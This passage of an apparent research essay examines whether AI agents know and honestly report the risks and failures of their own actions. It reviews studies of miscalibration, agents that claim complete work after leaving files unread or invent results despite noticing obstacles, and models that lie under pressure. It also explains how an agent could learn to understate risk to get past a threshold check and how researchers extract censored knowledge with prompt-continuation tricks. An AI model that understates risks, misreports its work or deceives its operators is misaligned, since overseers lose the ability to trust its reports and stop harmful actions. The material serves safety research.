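Suppose the true probability is 0.01, but the agent estimates it at 0.00005. By the agent's estimate, the expected harm is 0.5, so the action looks worthwhile. The actual expected harm is 100, for a gain of 1. Yet if all the agent's forecasts are like this one, its ECE is only 0.00995, about the same as GPT-5.2-Codex's after the repair.

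ECE measures the distance between forecast and actual probabilities, so it barely registers a forecast of 0.00005 when the true probability is 0.01. But the decision depends on which side of the threshold the forecast falls, and this forecast is too low by a factor of 200. An agent that estimates a 50% danger at 40% has ten times the calibration error, but the mistake does no harm because the agent declines to act at either figure.

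Binning can hide the problem altogether. With ten equal bins, every forecast below 0.1 goes into the same bin. Suppose half of an agent's actions carry a 0.01 risk of harm, which it estimates at 0.00005, and the other half carry a 0.00005 risk, which it estimates at 0.01. The average forecast in the bin matches the average frequency of harm, so the ECE is zero, yet the agent would take the dangerous actions and refuse the safe ones.

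Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, suggest that users of high-risk systems may prefer the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. This helps when an average would dilute a serious error that affects only a few forecasts. It doesn't help here because the largest gap is only about 0.01.

The choice of scoring rule matters more. If the true rate of harm is 1 in 100, an honest forecast of 0.01 has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, and the agent's forecast of 0.00005 scores 0.0100, about 1% worse. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty rises from 0.056 to 0.099, more than 75% worse. Both rules are proper, but the logarithmic one heavily penalises a forecaster for giving a near-zero probability to something that then happens. Training on it pushes the agent harder towards the right figure, provided that the harm occurs in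 training. At that rate, there is a 37% chance that 100 trials contain no case of it.

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) states a general theorem that forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if nobody who trusts them has "swap regret". A person has swap regret if they could have done better by replacing one of their actions with another every time they chose it. For imperfectly calibrated forecasts, Hu and Wu's *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) considers decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, and *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) states that the worst loss from miscalibration is no larger than the expected calibration error (ECE).

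The theorem is correct, but it gives almost no protection when the stakes are this high. In the example, the payoffs run from −9,999 to 1, a range of 10,000, so the bound is 10,000 × 0.00995, or 99.5. The agent's actual loss, compared with doing nothing, is 99. To guarantee a loss below 1, developers would need an ECE below 0.0001.

### How many trials it takes

Could developers establish by testing that a failure rate is low enough? If each trial fails independently with probability r, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that r is below 1 in 10,000, they need enough clean trials that a rate of 1 in 10,000 would have produced such a run at most 5% of the time:

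0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 30,000.

That is the number if nothing goes wrong. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in all.

Developers need far fewer trials to catch a gross error than to prove an agent safe. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100, then 300 trials have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure, so a few hundred trials would probably expose the agent that put this risk at 0.00005.

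However, the grid's operators learn little from thirty thousand clean runs on ordinary repairs about what the agent does when a city is about to lose power and the only spare line is overdue for maintenance. If that situation comes up once in a thousand runs, observing it 300 times takes about 300,000 runs. Developers can stage it instead, but then the result depends on how realistic the staging is and whether the agent treats it as real.

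Many reckless acts are far more likely than 1 in 10,000 to cause harm. An agent that ends every job on a shared server is nearly certain to destroy someone's work. A 50% forecast of that harm would be poorly calibrated but still high enough to stop the agent. Coarse calibration with decent discrimination between harmful and safe actions could prevent much of this ordinary damage. Forecasts need to be accurate at 1 in 10,000 for harms that are both rare and severe, where accuracy matters most and is hardest to achieve.

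### A calibrated agent that does not care

So far the agent has weighed the harm correctly and misjudged only its probability. Suppose instead that it correctly puts the probability at 0.01, but its training has led it to assign the harm a severity of 10 instead of 10,000. It calculates an expected harm of 0.1 against a benefit of 1, so it acts. The actual expected loss is again 100. This is case 5, in which the agent knows of the danger and goes ahead. Better calibration would not change its decision, because its probability estimate is already correct.

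The remedy is to have the agent state the probability of harm and let a person or a separate program stop the action if that probability is above a threshold. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that calibrated confidence reports could trigger closer human oversight when a system has low confidence that it will perform well. It also warns that such reports may be harder to get from a system that can plan to deceive the people assessing it.

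A reckless agent has no such plan, but it may still learn to understate risks. A proper scoring rule makes honest forecasts optimal only if the forecast doesn't affect the agent's other rewards. Suppose developers give the agent a point for each completed task, subtract its Brier score, and stop any action whose risk it rates above 1 in 10,000. An agent that believes the risk is 0.01 loses about 0.0001 of a point, on average, by reporting 0.00005, but it keeps its chance of earning the full point for the task. Unless the developers also penalize the harm itself in training, the reward for finishing outweighs the reward for honest forecasting, and the agent learns to report figures that let it continue.

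Developers could avoid this by training the forecaster separately, with no reward for finishing the task. The forecaster would then have no incentive to give a low estimate, but it would need access to what the acting agent knows, which brings back the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

### Unfamiliar situations

A proper score rewards forecasts that are right on average over the situations in training. A good score is therefore weak evidence about forecasts in situations that rarely or never occurred there. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the data used to repair a model's calibration come from the same distribution as the data used to test it. Silva Filho and colleagues' survey excludes most kinds of change between the two datasets.

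A change in the mix of cases can make an agent miscalibrated, even if it has met every kind of case before. Suppose a tenth of the power lines in the training region are old, and an old line has a 10% chance of failing under heavy load, while a new one never fails. An agent that cannot tell old lines from new gives every line a 1% chance of failure and is perfectly calibrated. The utility then moves it to a region where half the lines are old. The agent still gives every line a 1% chance, but 5% of them fail under heavy load.

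Better discrimination would have prevented this. An agent that gave old lines 10% and new lines zero would be calibrated in both regions, whatever the mix. This gives developers another reason to care about AUROC as well as ECE, because forecasts based on the actual causes of failure can be applied to new places more safely than forecasts based only on an average.

But discrimination learned from old cases may not carry over to new ones. A line of a new design might fail for a reason that no line in training did. Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar prompts among the causes of language model errors, and give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Some models may get this wrong because the question resembles a more common one. An agent could similarly misjudge a new danger by treating it like the most similar case from its training, and its confidence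 might not reveal the mistake.

### Asking first and acting cautiously

An agent can ask its operators instead of acting alone or giving up. Suppose the delay from asking loses 0.1 in value, and the operators always recognise a real danger. Asking then avoids an expected harm of 10,000p, where p is the probability of harm, so it beats acting alone once p exceeds 1 in 100,000.

Under this rule, the agent that wrongly puts a 1% risk at 0.00005 would ask its operators. Its forecast is below the threshold for acting but above the threshold for asking, and the operators would catch its error. When asking takes little time or effort, agents can underestimate a risk by a fairly large factor without doing harm. The protection fails if the forecast is lower still, say 1 in a million, or if the agent never considers the harm.

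This protection also depends on operators paying attention. If a calibrated agent asks about every action that carries a risk of 0.00005, then 19,999 of every 20,000 questions concern actions that would have been harmless. People who approve that many requests are likely to stop reading them. Better discrimination would let the agent ask about only the few actions that need review.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) recommends both deferring to a person and falling back on risk-averse decisions when uncertainty is large, such as on inputs unlike the training data. It adds that doing this reliably in unfamiliar situations would require better uncertainty estimates than techniques at the time could provide. Both measures depend on the agent recognizing its own uncertainty, and unfamiliar situations tend to impair that ability.

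A cautious rule can reduce this reliance by treating a lack of evidence as a reason not to act. The agent could act only if the highest probability of harm consistent with its evidence, rather than its best guess, is below the threshold. After n comparable trials without a failure, that upper limit is about 3/n at 95% confidence. After 300 such trials, the agent would have to allow for a risk of 1 in 100, and would not take an action that could do 10,000 units of harm until it had completed 30,000 such trials. In a new kind of situation it has no comparable trials, so it would stop by default.

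The drawback is that such an agent refuses a great many safe actions. On the evening when the city is about to lose power, stopping could also be harmful, and a rule based only on the risks of acting would not account for this. The agent also has to judge which past trials are comparable. If it treats a worn line as an ordinary line, it will count thousands of irrelevant successes as evidence that acting is safe. Someone other than the agent could make that judgement, for instance by listing in advance the kinds of action that always need approval.

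Other precautions do not depend on the agent's forecasts. To reduce harm that an AI system causes unknowingly, Shah and colleagues recommend making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, using "shields" that check that an action is safe before it happens, and introducing systems in stages. They expect such ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. Later proposals combine estimates of harm with honest reports to get firmer guarantees.

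Limiting the damage also makes the statistics more manageable. If the utility installs a breaker that disconnects an overloaded line before it burns out, and this reduces the worst loss from 10,000 to 100, the agent may act on any risk below 1 in 100. Developers can check that rate with about 300 trials without a failure. An agent whose forecasts are off by a few tenths of a percentage point will usually still make the right choice.

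## Experiments on whether agents know how likely they are to fail

In experiments, agents often misjudge their own chances of success by tens of percentage points. Most of the evidence comes from software tasks, where automatic tests check whether the agent succeeded. These forecasts are only a rough guide to how well agents judge whether an action will do harm, which is the judgement that matters for recklessness.

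### Coding agents before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempt 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software repairs that change 107 lines across four files on average. A second agent, running on the same model, estimated the chance that the repair would succeed. It could read and search the code but not run the tests.

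The researchers asked for estimates at several points. Before the work, the second agent saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, it read the record of what the first agent had done so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, and in one version the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
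| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were badly overconfident, and their estimates were barely better than chance at separating successful repairs from failed ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher, and only 11% of the estimates for successful repairs were below 30%.

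For every model, AUROC was lower for estimates made after seeing the finished patch than for those made before the work, although the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. In one task, which concerned a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the estimator first gave a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk, that the agent might not know the setting's exact name. After reading a plausible patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from how hard the task is.

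Confidence fell as the work went on in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. But it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so a drop in confidence gave an operator no reason to stop any particular run. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 17%, below its actual success rate.

Looking for bugs improved calibration, reducing the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working, but it failed. The reviewer that looked for bugs gave it 25%, because it noticed that a later step would drop the new data.

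For GPT, however, the bug search lowered estimates by 11 points on successful repairs and 12 on failed ones, so it made the reviewer more pessimistic without helping it tell the two apart. Simple rescaling can't help with that either, but it improved GPT's calibration far more. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed repairs and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8, as they should if the reviewers were finding real faults. With only 100 tasks, neither difference was statistically significant.

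### Newer models

Developers have since released more capable models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave these four and ten other models 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database. Agents had 4 to 18 hours per task. They could usually test their work on some cases, but their final score came from hidden ones.

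The agents scored an average of 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the visible ones, and their forecasts of their hidden scores were 21 points too high. An agent that simply predicted its visible score would have been about 18 points too high, so the agents seem to have made little or no allowance for the drop.

These forecasts were of a score rather than a chance of success, so the 21 points are not directly comparable with the gaps for the older models. Cole and colleagues also rejected tasks on which leading models already did well, which makes overestimates more likely. The agents' own tests were still somewhat informative, since picking the one of eight attempts with the highest visible score gave about half the improvement of picking the one with the highest hidden score.

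Some models are much more overconfident than others. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models for their chance of success on command-line tasks before they started. GLM-5.2 overestimated its chance by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. Ability alone can explain part of such a difference. A model that always said 90% would look less overconfident as it solved more tasks, even if it had learned nothing about its own limits.

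### Tools and the timing of doubt

The tools an agent uses also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, without tools, with tools, and after training to use them. They compared its average confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, no extra training | Tool, with training |
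|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (NQ) | Web search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| General knowledge (HotpotQA) | Web search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Running code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | Running code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Web search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, and running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues think this is because faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something. The model may treat the search itself as verification.

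The grid agent could make the same mistake. If it looks up the worn line and finds an old inspection record, the lookup succeeds and nothing indicates that the record is out of date. A simulation of the line under load would be more likely to expose the problem. But the experiment used one small model on short questions, so it is weak evidence about how large agents behave.

Another approach estimates an agent's chance of success from its behaviour throughout the task, rather than from the agent's own estimate. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) took the probability that a model gave to each piece of text it wrote (its token probabilities). They summarised these in 48 measurements, such as how much confidence varied within a step and how it changed between steps. They then used past runs to train a simple statistical model to convert the measurements into a chance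 of success.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this method had an ECE of 0.10, against 0.45 for the agent's stated confidence, and an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.59. On another hard test, Humanity's Last Exam, ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.03 but AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. The method's confidence scores there closely matched how often the agent failed, but were not much better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. A version trained on several datasets also had the lowest ECE on GAIA, a set of tool-use tasks it was not trained on.

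A warning must also come early enough to prevent harm. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models state their confidence at every step of long research tasks. At the last step, stated confidence predicted well whether the answer was right, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities had an AUROC above 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 nine tenths of the way through.

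Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing their approach. On one benchmark, agents abandoned a line of search at least once in 87% of runs, so their early confidence often concerned an approach they later dropped. They recommend using the final confidence to decide whether to start again. That works for a research question, where a wrong answer does no damage until someone uses it. But the grid agent may switch the power halfway through its task, when its stated confidence is still an unreliable measure of whether it will succeed.

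### Whether the error is in the belief or the report

An agent that reports a 73% chance of success but succeeds 35% of the time may really expect to succeed (case 3, wrongly confident), or it may have a lower estimate that it does not report (case 2, unvoiced doubts). Methods that reveal what a model believes would help only with case 2.

Early results were encouraging. Kaddour and colleagues credit *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) with showing that models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. That work tested much older models on single questions, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent can foresee the result of a long task.

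More recent studies show that the way a model reports its confidence adds errors. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it had to give a number. Because only the form of the answer differed, much of the 80% error rate must come from how the model reported its confidence.

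*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on a hard multiple-choice test. For every main model it tested, stated confidence had a higher expected calibration error than token probabilities, by 0.29 to 0.58. These models were weak and got fewer than 30% of the questions right.

A method that also works on leading models is to ask the same question many times and treat contradictory answers as a sign of doubt. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a score for how well the confidence of a model's wording matches this doubt. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. The best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so they often sound sure of an answer that they would contradict on another try. This looks like case 2, although a model could give inconsistent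 answers without representing any doubt while giving them.

Other researchers look for signs of doubt in a model's internal activations. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained probes on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one model, a weighted sum of the activations had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly, even when the prompt didn't mention confidence. A different weighted sum tracked the model's stated confidence, and the two sums were almost unrelated. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have information about their accuracy but fail to use it when they state their confidence. Steering the stated confidence towards the probe's estimate improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

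Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, found a small group of components that raise stated confidence in two models with 3 billion parameters. Altering those components' activity cut ECE on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other. But they found the components using cases where a model became less confident when they replaced its wrong answer with the right one. A model that is more confident in a false answer than in the true one seems to be mistaken, which is closer to case 3.

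Better calibration from a probe is also weaker evidence of hidden doubt than better discrimination is. Researchers train the probe on records of which answers were right, so it can learn the model's overall success rate from those records even if the model has no information about it. Rescaling stated confidence uses outside information in the same way. To rank right answers above wrong ones, however, the probe must use information in the model's activations.

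Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, measured both for three models that forecast world events.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

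For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe ranked forecasts no better than the model's own stated probabilities. There is therefore no sign that the model had useful information about its uncertainty beyond what it stated; its stated probabilities were simply too high. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe ranked forecasts better than the stated probabilities, and this advantage remained after a check for answers or probabilities that had leaked into the text used for the probe. After the same check, the probe's advantage for GLM-4.7-Flash could be due to chance.

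The GLM-4.5-Air result is the clearest sign of case 2 here, but with an AUROC of 0.78, the probe still ranks the wrong forecast above the right one in more than a fifth of right-wrong pairs. Such a probe may therefore be unable to detect many of the model's errors. When a probe does succeed, it may be combining clues, such as how obscure a topic is, that the model never combined into a judgement.

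Evidence of this kind about agents is scarcer. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) probed three small coding models on three kinds of task. In all nine combinations of model and task, a method based on internal activations distinguished successes from failures better than token probabilities did. For the largest model on database queries, the method's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.62 for token probabilities. But the researchers did not ask the agents how confident they were, so the result cannot show whether the agents had doubts they did not report. Stated confidence can also be more informative than token probabilities. In the research tasks of Li and colleagues, final stated confidence had the higher AUROC for every model on every benchmark.

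### Noticing a problem and carrying on

Sometimes an agent's own record shows that it had the relevant information. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the Tara Research Team asked agents built on twelve models to review every file in a set. The agents left some files unread in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the final report claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. Each run's record showed which files the agent had opened, though an agent might lose track of this over a long session.

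Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, tested more directly whether recognising a problem changes what an agent does. They altered 64 command-line tasks so that nobody could properly complete them. In one, the agent had to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. An agent running on GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of the tasks (84%), but it also stopped, gave the right reason and avoided inventing a result in only 26 (41%).

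The scoring was strict, so not every agent counted in the gap knowingly carried on despite the obstacle. Still, agents often recognised the obstacle and failed to respond properly. Better calibration would do little for these agents, since they had already found the problem. Their behaviour is closer to case 5 (knows, is open about it and acts anyway) if they would admit the obstacle when asked, and otherwise closer to case 1 (knows and does not report).

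Chen and colleagues then changed the model's harness, the instructions and software that control how it works, without changing the model itself. On the 64 tasks they used to choose the changes, the share of correct responses rose from 45% to 94%. The results of a similar search for harness changes, using customer-service tasks for a shop, did not carry over to new cases, where the score on impossible requests stayed at 25% and success on possible ones fell from 59% to 28%. Rewarding an agent only for stopping can make it worse at ordinary work without making it better at recognising when to stop.

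### Rewarding calibration in training

Developers can also reward a model for accurate confidence during training. Damani and colleagues proposed a simple way to do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is a Brier score, so the model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right, p, which earns it p². It can therefore gain both by being honest about its chances and by improving them.

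This reward gives a weak model little incentive to improve. Going from 10% to 20% accuracy raises the best expected reward by only 0.03, from 0.01 to 0.04, whereas an ordinary reward for correct answers would rise by 0.10. Xuan and colleagues point out that a model can also avoid any penalty by always predicting failure, because an answer given with zero confidence earns zero whether it is right or wrong.

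When Xuan and colleagues tried the method on search agents, it usually gave the lowest calibration error, but it reduced accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. For their 3-billion-parameter model on one set of questions, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.09, while accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. They designed another reward under which any right answer earns more than any wrong one. On the same questions, this reward kept accuracy at 46% and reduced ECE to 0.30. The agent also became somewhat better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.60 to 0.70.

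For an agent, the confidence that matters is its confidence that the whole task will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At each step, the agent chose an action and stated its chance of completing the task. Training scored each estimate against the final result.

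The agent's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually failed, since its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. But its forecasts also became more useful. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, the share that belonged to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Its success rate on the tasks hardly changed.

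Hathidara then separated two skills that an overall AUROC mixes together: telling easy tasks from hard ones, and telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. On ALFWorld, training improved the overall ranking of early steps but did not detectably improve comparisons between attempts at the same task, so the agent had learned to recognise tasks it would fail rather than attempts that were going wrong.

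The training signal partly explains this. The model tries each task several times, and when every attempt fails, it learns only to be less confident about that task. In a second environment, TextWorld, comparisons between attempts improved over the first few steps, so the missing skill may be learnable, but the gain disappeared over the full task.

A trained grid agent might similarly learn that rerouting power during peak demand often goes badly, and report this before it starts. Such warnings would help operators decide which jobs to give it. They would be less useful once the agent had started a job that usually goes well and was about to overload a worn line. Hathidara's agent also stated its confidence after choosing each action, so an operator or another program would have to use that number to stop the action.

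### Failing at a task and harming other people

The experiments measured how well agents predict failure, and an agent could be good at that but poor at predicting harm. The Anthropic model that ended every user's jobs on a server succeeded at its task, since it ended the one job the researcher wanted to end. If it had estimated a 99% chance of success beforehand, that estimate could have been well calibrated. Conversely, a failed repair may harm nobody if automatic tests catch it.

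Agents may be worse at foreseeing damage, partly because harm to other people often produces no signal that the agent can see. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that wrote code to operate a company's business software. Faulty code produced error messages, but poor business decisions and breaches of company policy usually did not. The agent almost always reported success, whatever the result. Calibration training would face the same difficulty, because it needs a record of what went wrong, and developers rarely have one for harms outside the task.

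Some harms may be easier to foresee than failure. An agent may be unable to tell whether a complicated patch will pass hidden tests, but easily see that a command will delete a shared folder. Agents that are overconfident about difficult repairs are therefore not necessarily as overconfident about obvious damage.

Severe harm is also much rarer than the failures in these experiments. The coding agents failed at 65% to 78% of their repairs, so 100 tasks were enough to reveal a large error in their estimates. The experiments cannot show whether an agent can distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000.

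Researchers also prompted the agents for their estimates, whereas an agent at work may never consider how likely it is to fail. In a more direct experiment, agents would work in a realistic copy of a shared system while researchers recorded any damage. Before some actions, chosen at random, the researchers would ask the agent how likely the action was to damage something outside the task. Comparing the answers with the actual damage would measure the agents' calibration about harm, and comparing these actions with the rest would show whether being asked made the agents more careful.

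## Experiments on knowledge that models hold back

To show that a model is holding something back, researchers need evidence of what it believes besides the statement they doubt. Some repeat the question in a setting that gives the model no reason to answer falsely. Others look for the answer in its activations. Both approaches have worked on recent models, but almost always for facts that the researchers already knew.

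### What models say under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents about 1,500 test cases built around facts that anyone can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. In each case, one prompt assigns the model a job, such as writing a press statement, that telling the truth would make harder. Other prompts usually ask about the same fact neutrally.

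The researchers determine what the model believes by asking a neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. Otherwise they compare the belief with what the model says under pressure, and count a lie if the two differ. The test measures honesty rather than truthfulness, because the verdict doesn't depend on whether the belief is true. A second model extracts the claims from the answers, and the resulting verdicts matched human labels in 86% of 150 sampled cases.

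In early 2025, the lying rates of ten well-known models ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more.

Scores have since risen. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private cases, lists honesty scores from about 42% to 96%. The score is the share of cases without a lie, so evasive answers and cases with no clear belief count as honest. These two groups make up roughly 25% to 35% of all cases. A model that scores 96% may therefore have plainly stated its belief in only 61% to 71% of cases.

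Anthropic runs the public MASK cases on its own models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists scores of 95.4% for that model and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 lied less often than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but more often than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. If the test had not changed between the two system cards, Mythos 5 would have scored between 90% and 95%.

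Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, scored lower than other Claude models since Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that it was more willing to write false claims when instructed to, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that such claims were false, but it wrote them anyway, partly because it judged them "low-harm".

This is unusually direct evidence that a model knew its statement was false. But the model was doing what its instructions asked, whereas a reckless agent's operators usually want the truth. Honesty in these two situations can change in opposite directions. In simulated conversations and tasks, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, even though its MASK score had fallen.

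Another test puts no pressure on the model. Anthropic asks about something that does not exist, once directly ("Does X exist?") and once in a way that assumes it exists ("How is X usually applied?"). A model passes only if it rejects the false premise both times. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Mythos Preview passed in 80% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 76%. Anthropic calls it dishonest to reject the premise in only one answer, because the model then accepts something it knows to be false. A milder explanation is that the second question did not prompt the model to consider whether X exists, which would make the failure more like case 4 (never considers the harm) than case 1 (knows and does not report).

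MASK also covers only false statements, not omissions. A test like MASK could count it as a lie if the grid agent told its operators that the worn line was sound, but it would not flag a message about cost and capacity that left the line out.

### Models trained to suppress facts

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) examines models that Chinese developers trained to censor political topics. When asked about these topics, the models often refuse, change the subject or state falsehoods, but they occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the information. The researchers used models that already gave false answers instead of training one to lie, as earlier studies had done, so the dishonesty is closer to what developers might meet in practice.

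The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on twelve topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. Qwen3-32B, one of the censored models, answered each question five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test.

The correct facts came from GPT-4.1-mini, which does not censor these topics. It answered each question 20 times. The researchers kept a fact only if it appeared in at least three answers and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, confirmed it. This left more than 1,500 facts.

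They then tried several ways of getting the facts out of the censored models:

- They instructed the model to be completely honest.
- They wrote the opening words of its answer and let it continue.
- They showed it 16 unrelated questions with true answers before asking the sensitive one.
- They trained it on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with the censored topics.
- They altered its activations, either to encourage truthfulness or to prevent refusals.
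- They dropped the chat format and gave it an unfinished document to continue, a method called next-token completion. In the document, a "Chinese AI" dodges the question, a commentator says that a more objective AI would answer differently, and the text breaks off just as an "Unbiased AI" begins to reply.

The table shows how two of these methods affected four of the five censored models. Gemini 3 Flash scored each answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness.

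| Model | Ordinary question | Unfinished document | True examples first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 15 | 83 | 77 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 76 | 51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43 | 63 | 66 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 17 | 35 | 26 |

GPT-4.1-mini scored 94 on the same questions. With the unfinished document, the share of DeepSeek-R1's answers that contained a falsehood fell from 38% to 6%, but no method removed falsehoods entirely. Telling Qwen3-32B to be honest raised its score from 43 to 52.

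None of the methods supplied the missing facts, so the models must already have had them. The methods did not necessarily make the models honest, though. Examples taken from random conversations also helped, and Casademunt and colleagues suspect that some of the best methods work by impairing a model's ability to hide information.

The "Unbiased AI" is also a character in a text, and the model writes what such a character would say. The researchers could check its answers against known facts. If nobody could check them, the answers might reflect the model's real beliefs or only what readers would expect an unbiased AI to say. The human simulator poses the same difficulty in theory.

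Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether a censored model could recognise its own false answers. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of false answers the model identified as false and the share of true answers it identified as true. Random guessing would score 50%.

| How the model was asked | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| To judge the answer as if another model had written it | 86% | 83% |
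| Whether it had said anything inaccurate in its last answer | 75% | 34% |

The smaller model did worse than chance on the direct question. It reported inaccuracies after 21% of its untruthful answers and 52% of its truthful ones. The grid's operators might therefore learn more by giving the agent's message to a fresh copy of the same model than by asking the agent whether the message was true. The copy would need to see everything the agent had seen, including the maintenance log.

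### Reading a concealed answer from activations

Researchers had looked for hidden knowledge inside models for several years before these tests. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2023), Burns and colleagues searched for a signal that took opposite values for a statement and its negation, without using labels for which statements were true. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) questioned whether such searches find knowledge or just the most prominent feature of the text. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2024), Mallen and colleagues trained models to make errors only in certain contexts, and could still read the correct answers from the models' activations.

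*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the Concealed Information Test from forensic psychology. In the original test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the detail the suspect recognises. In Dingeto's version, the researcher gives the model a question with several possible answers and looks for a distinctive pattern of activations at the correct one.

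To find the pattern, Dingeto uses questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. Let x be the list of activations at the end of an answer option. The pattern w is

w = average over these questions of (x for the correct option − average x for the wrong options).

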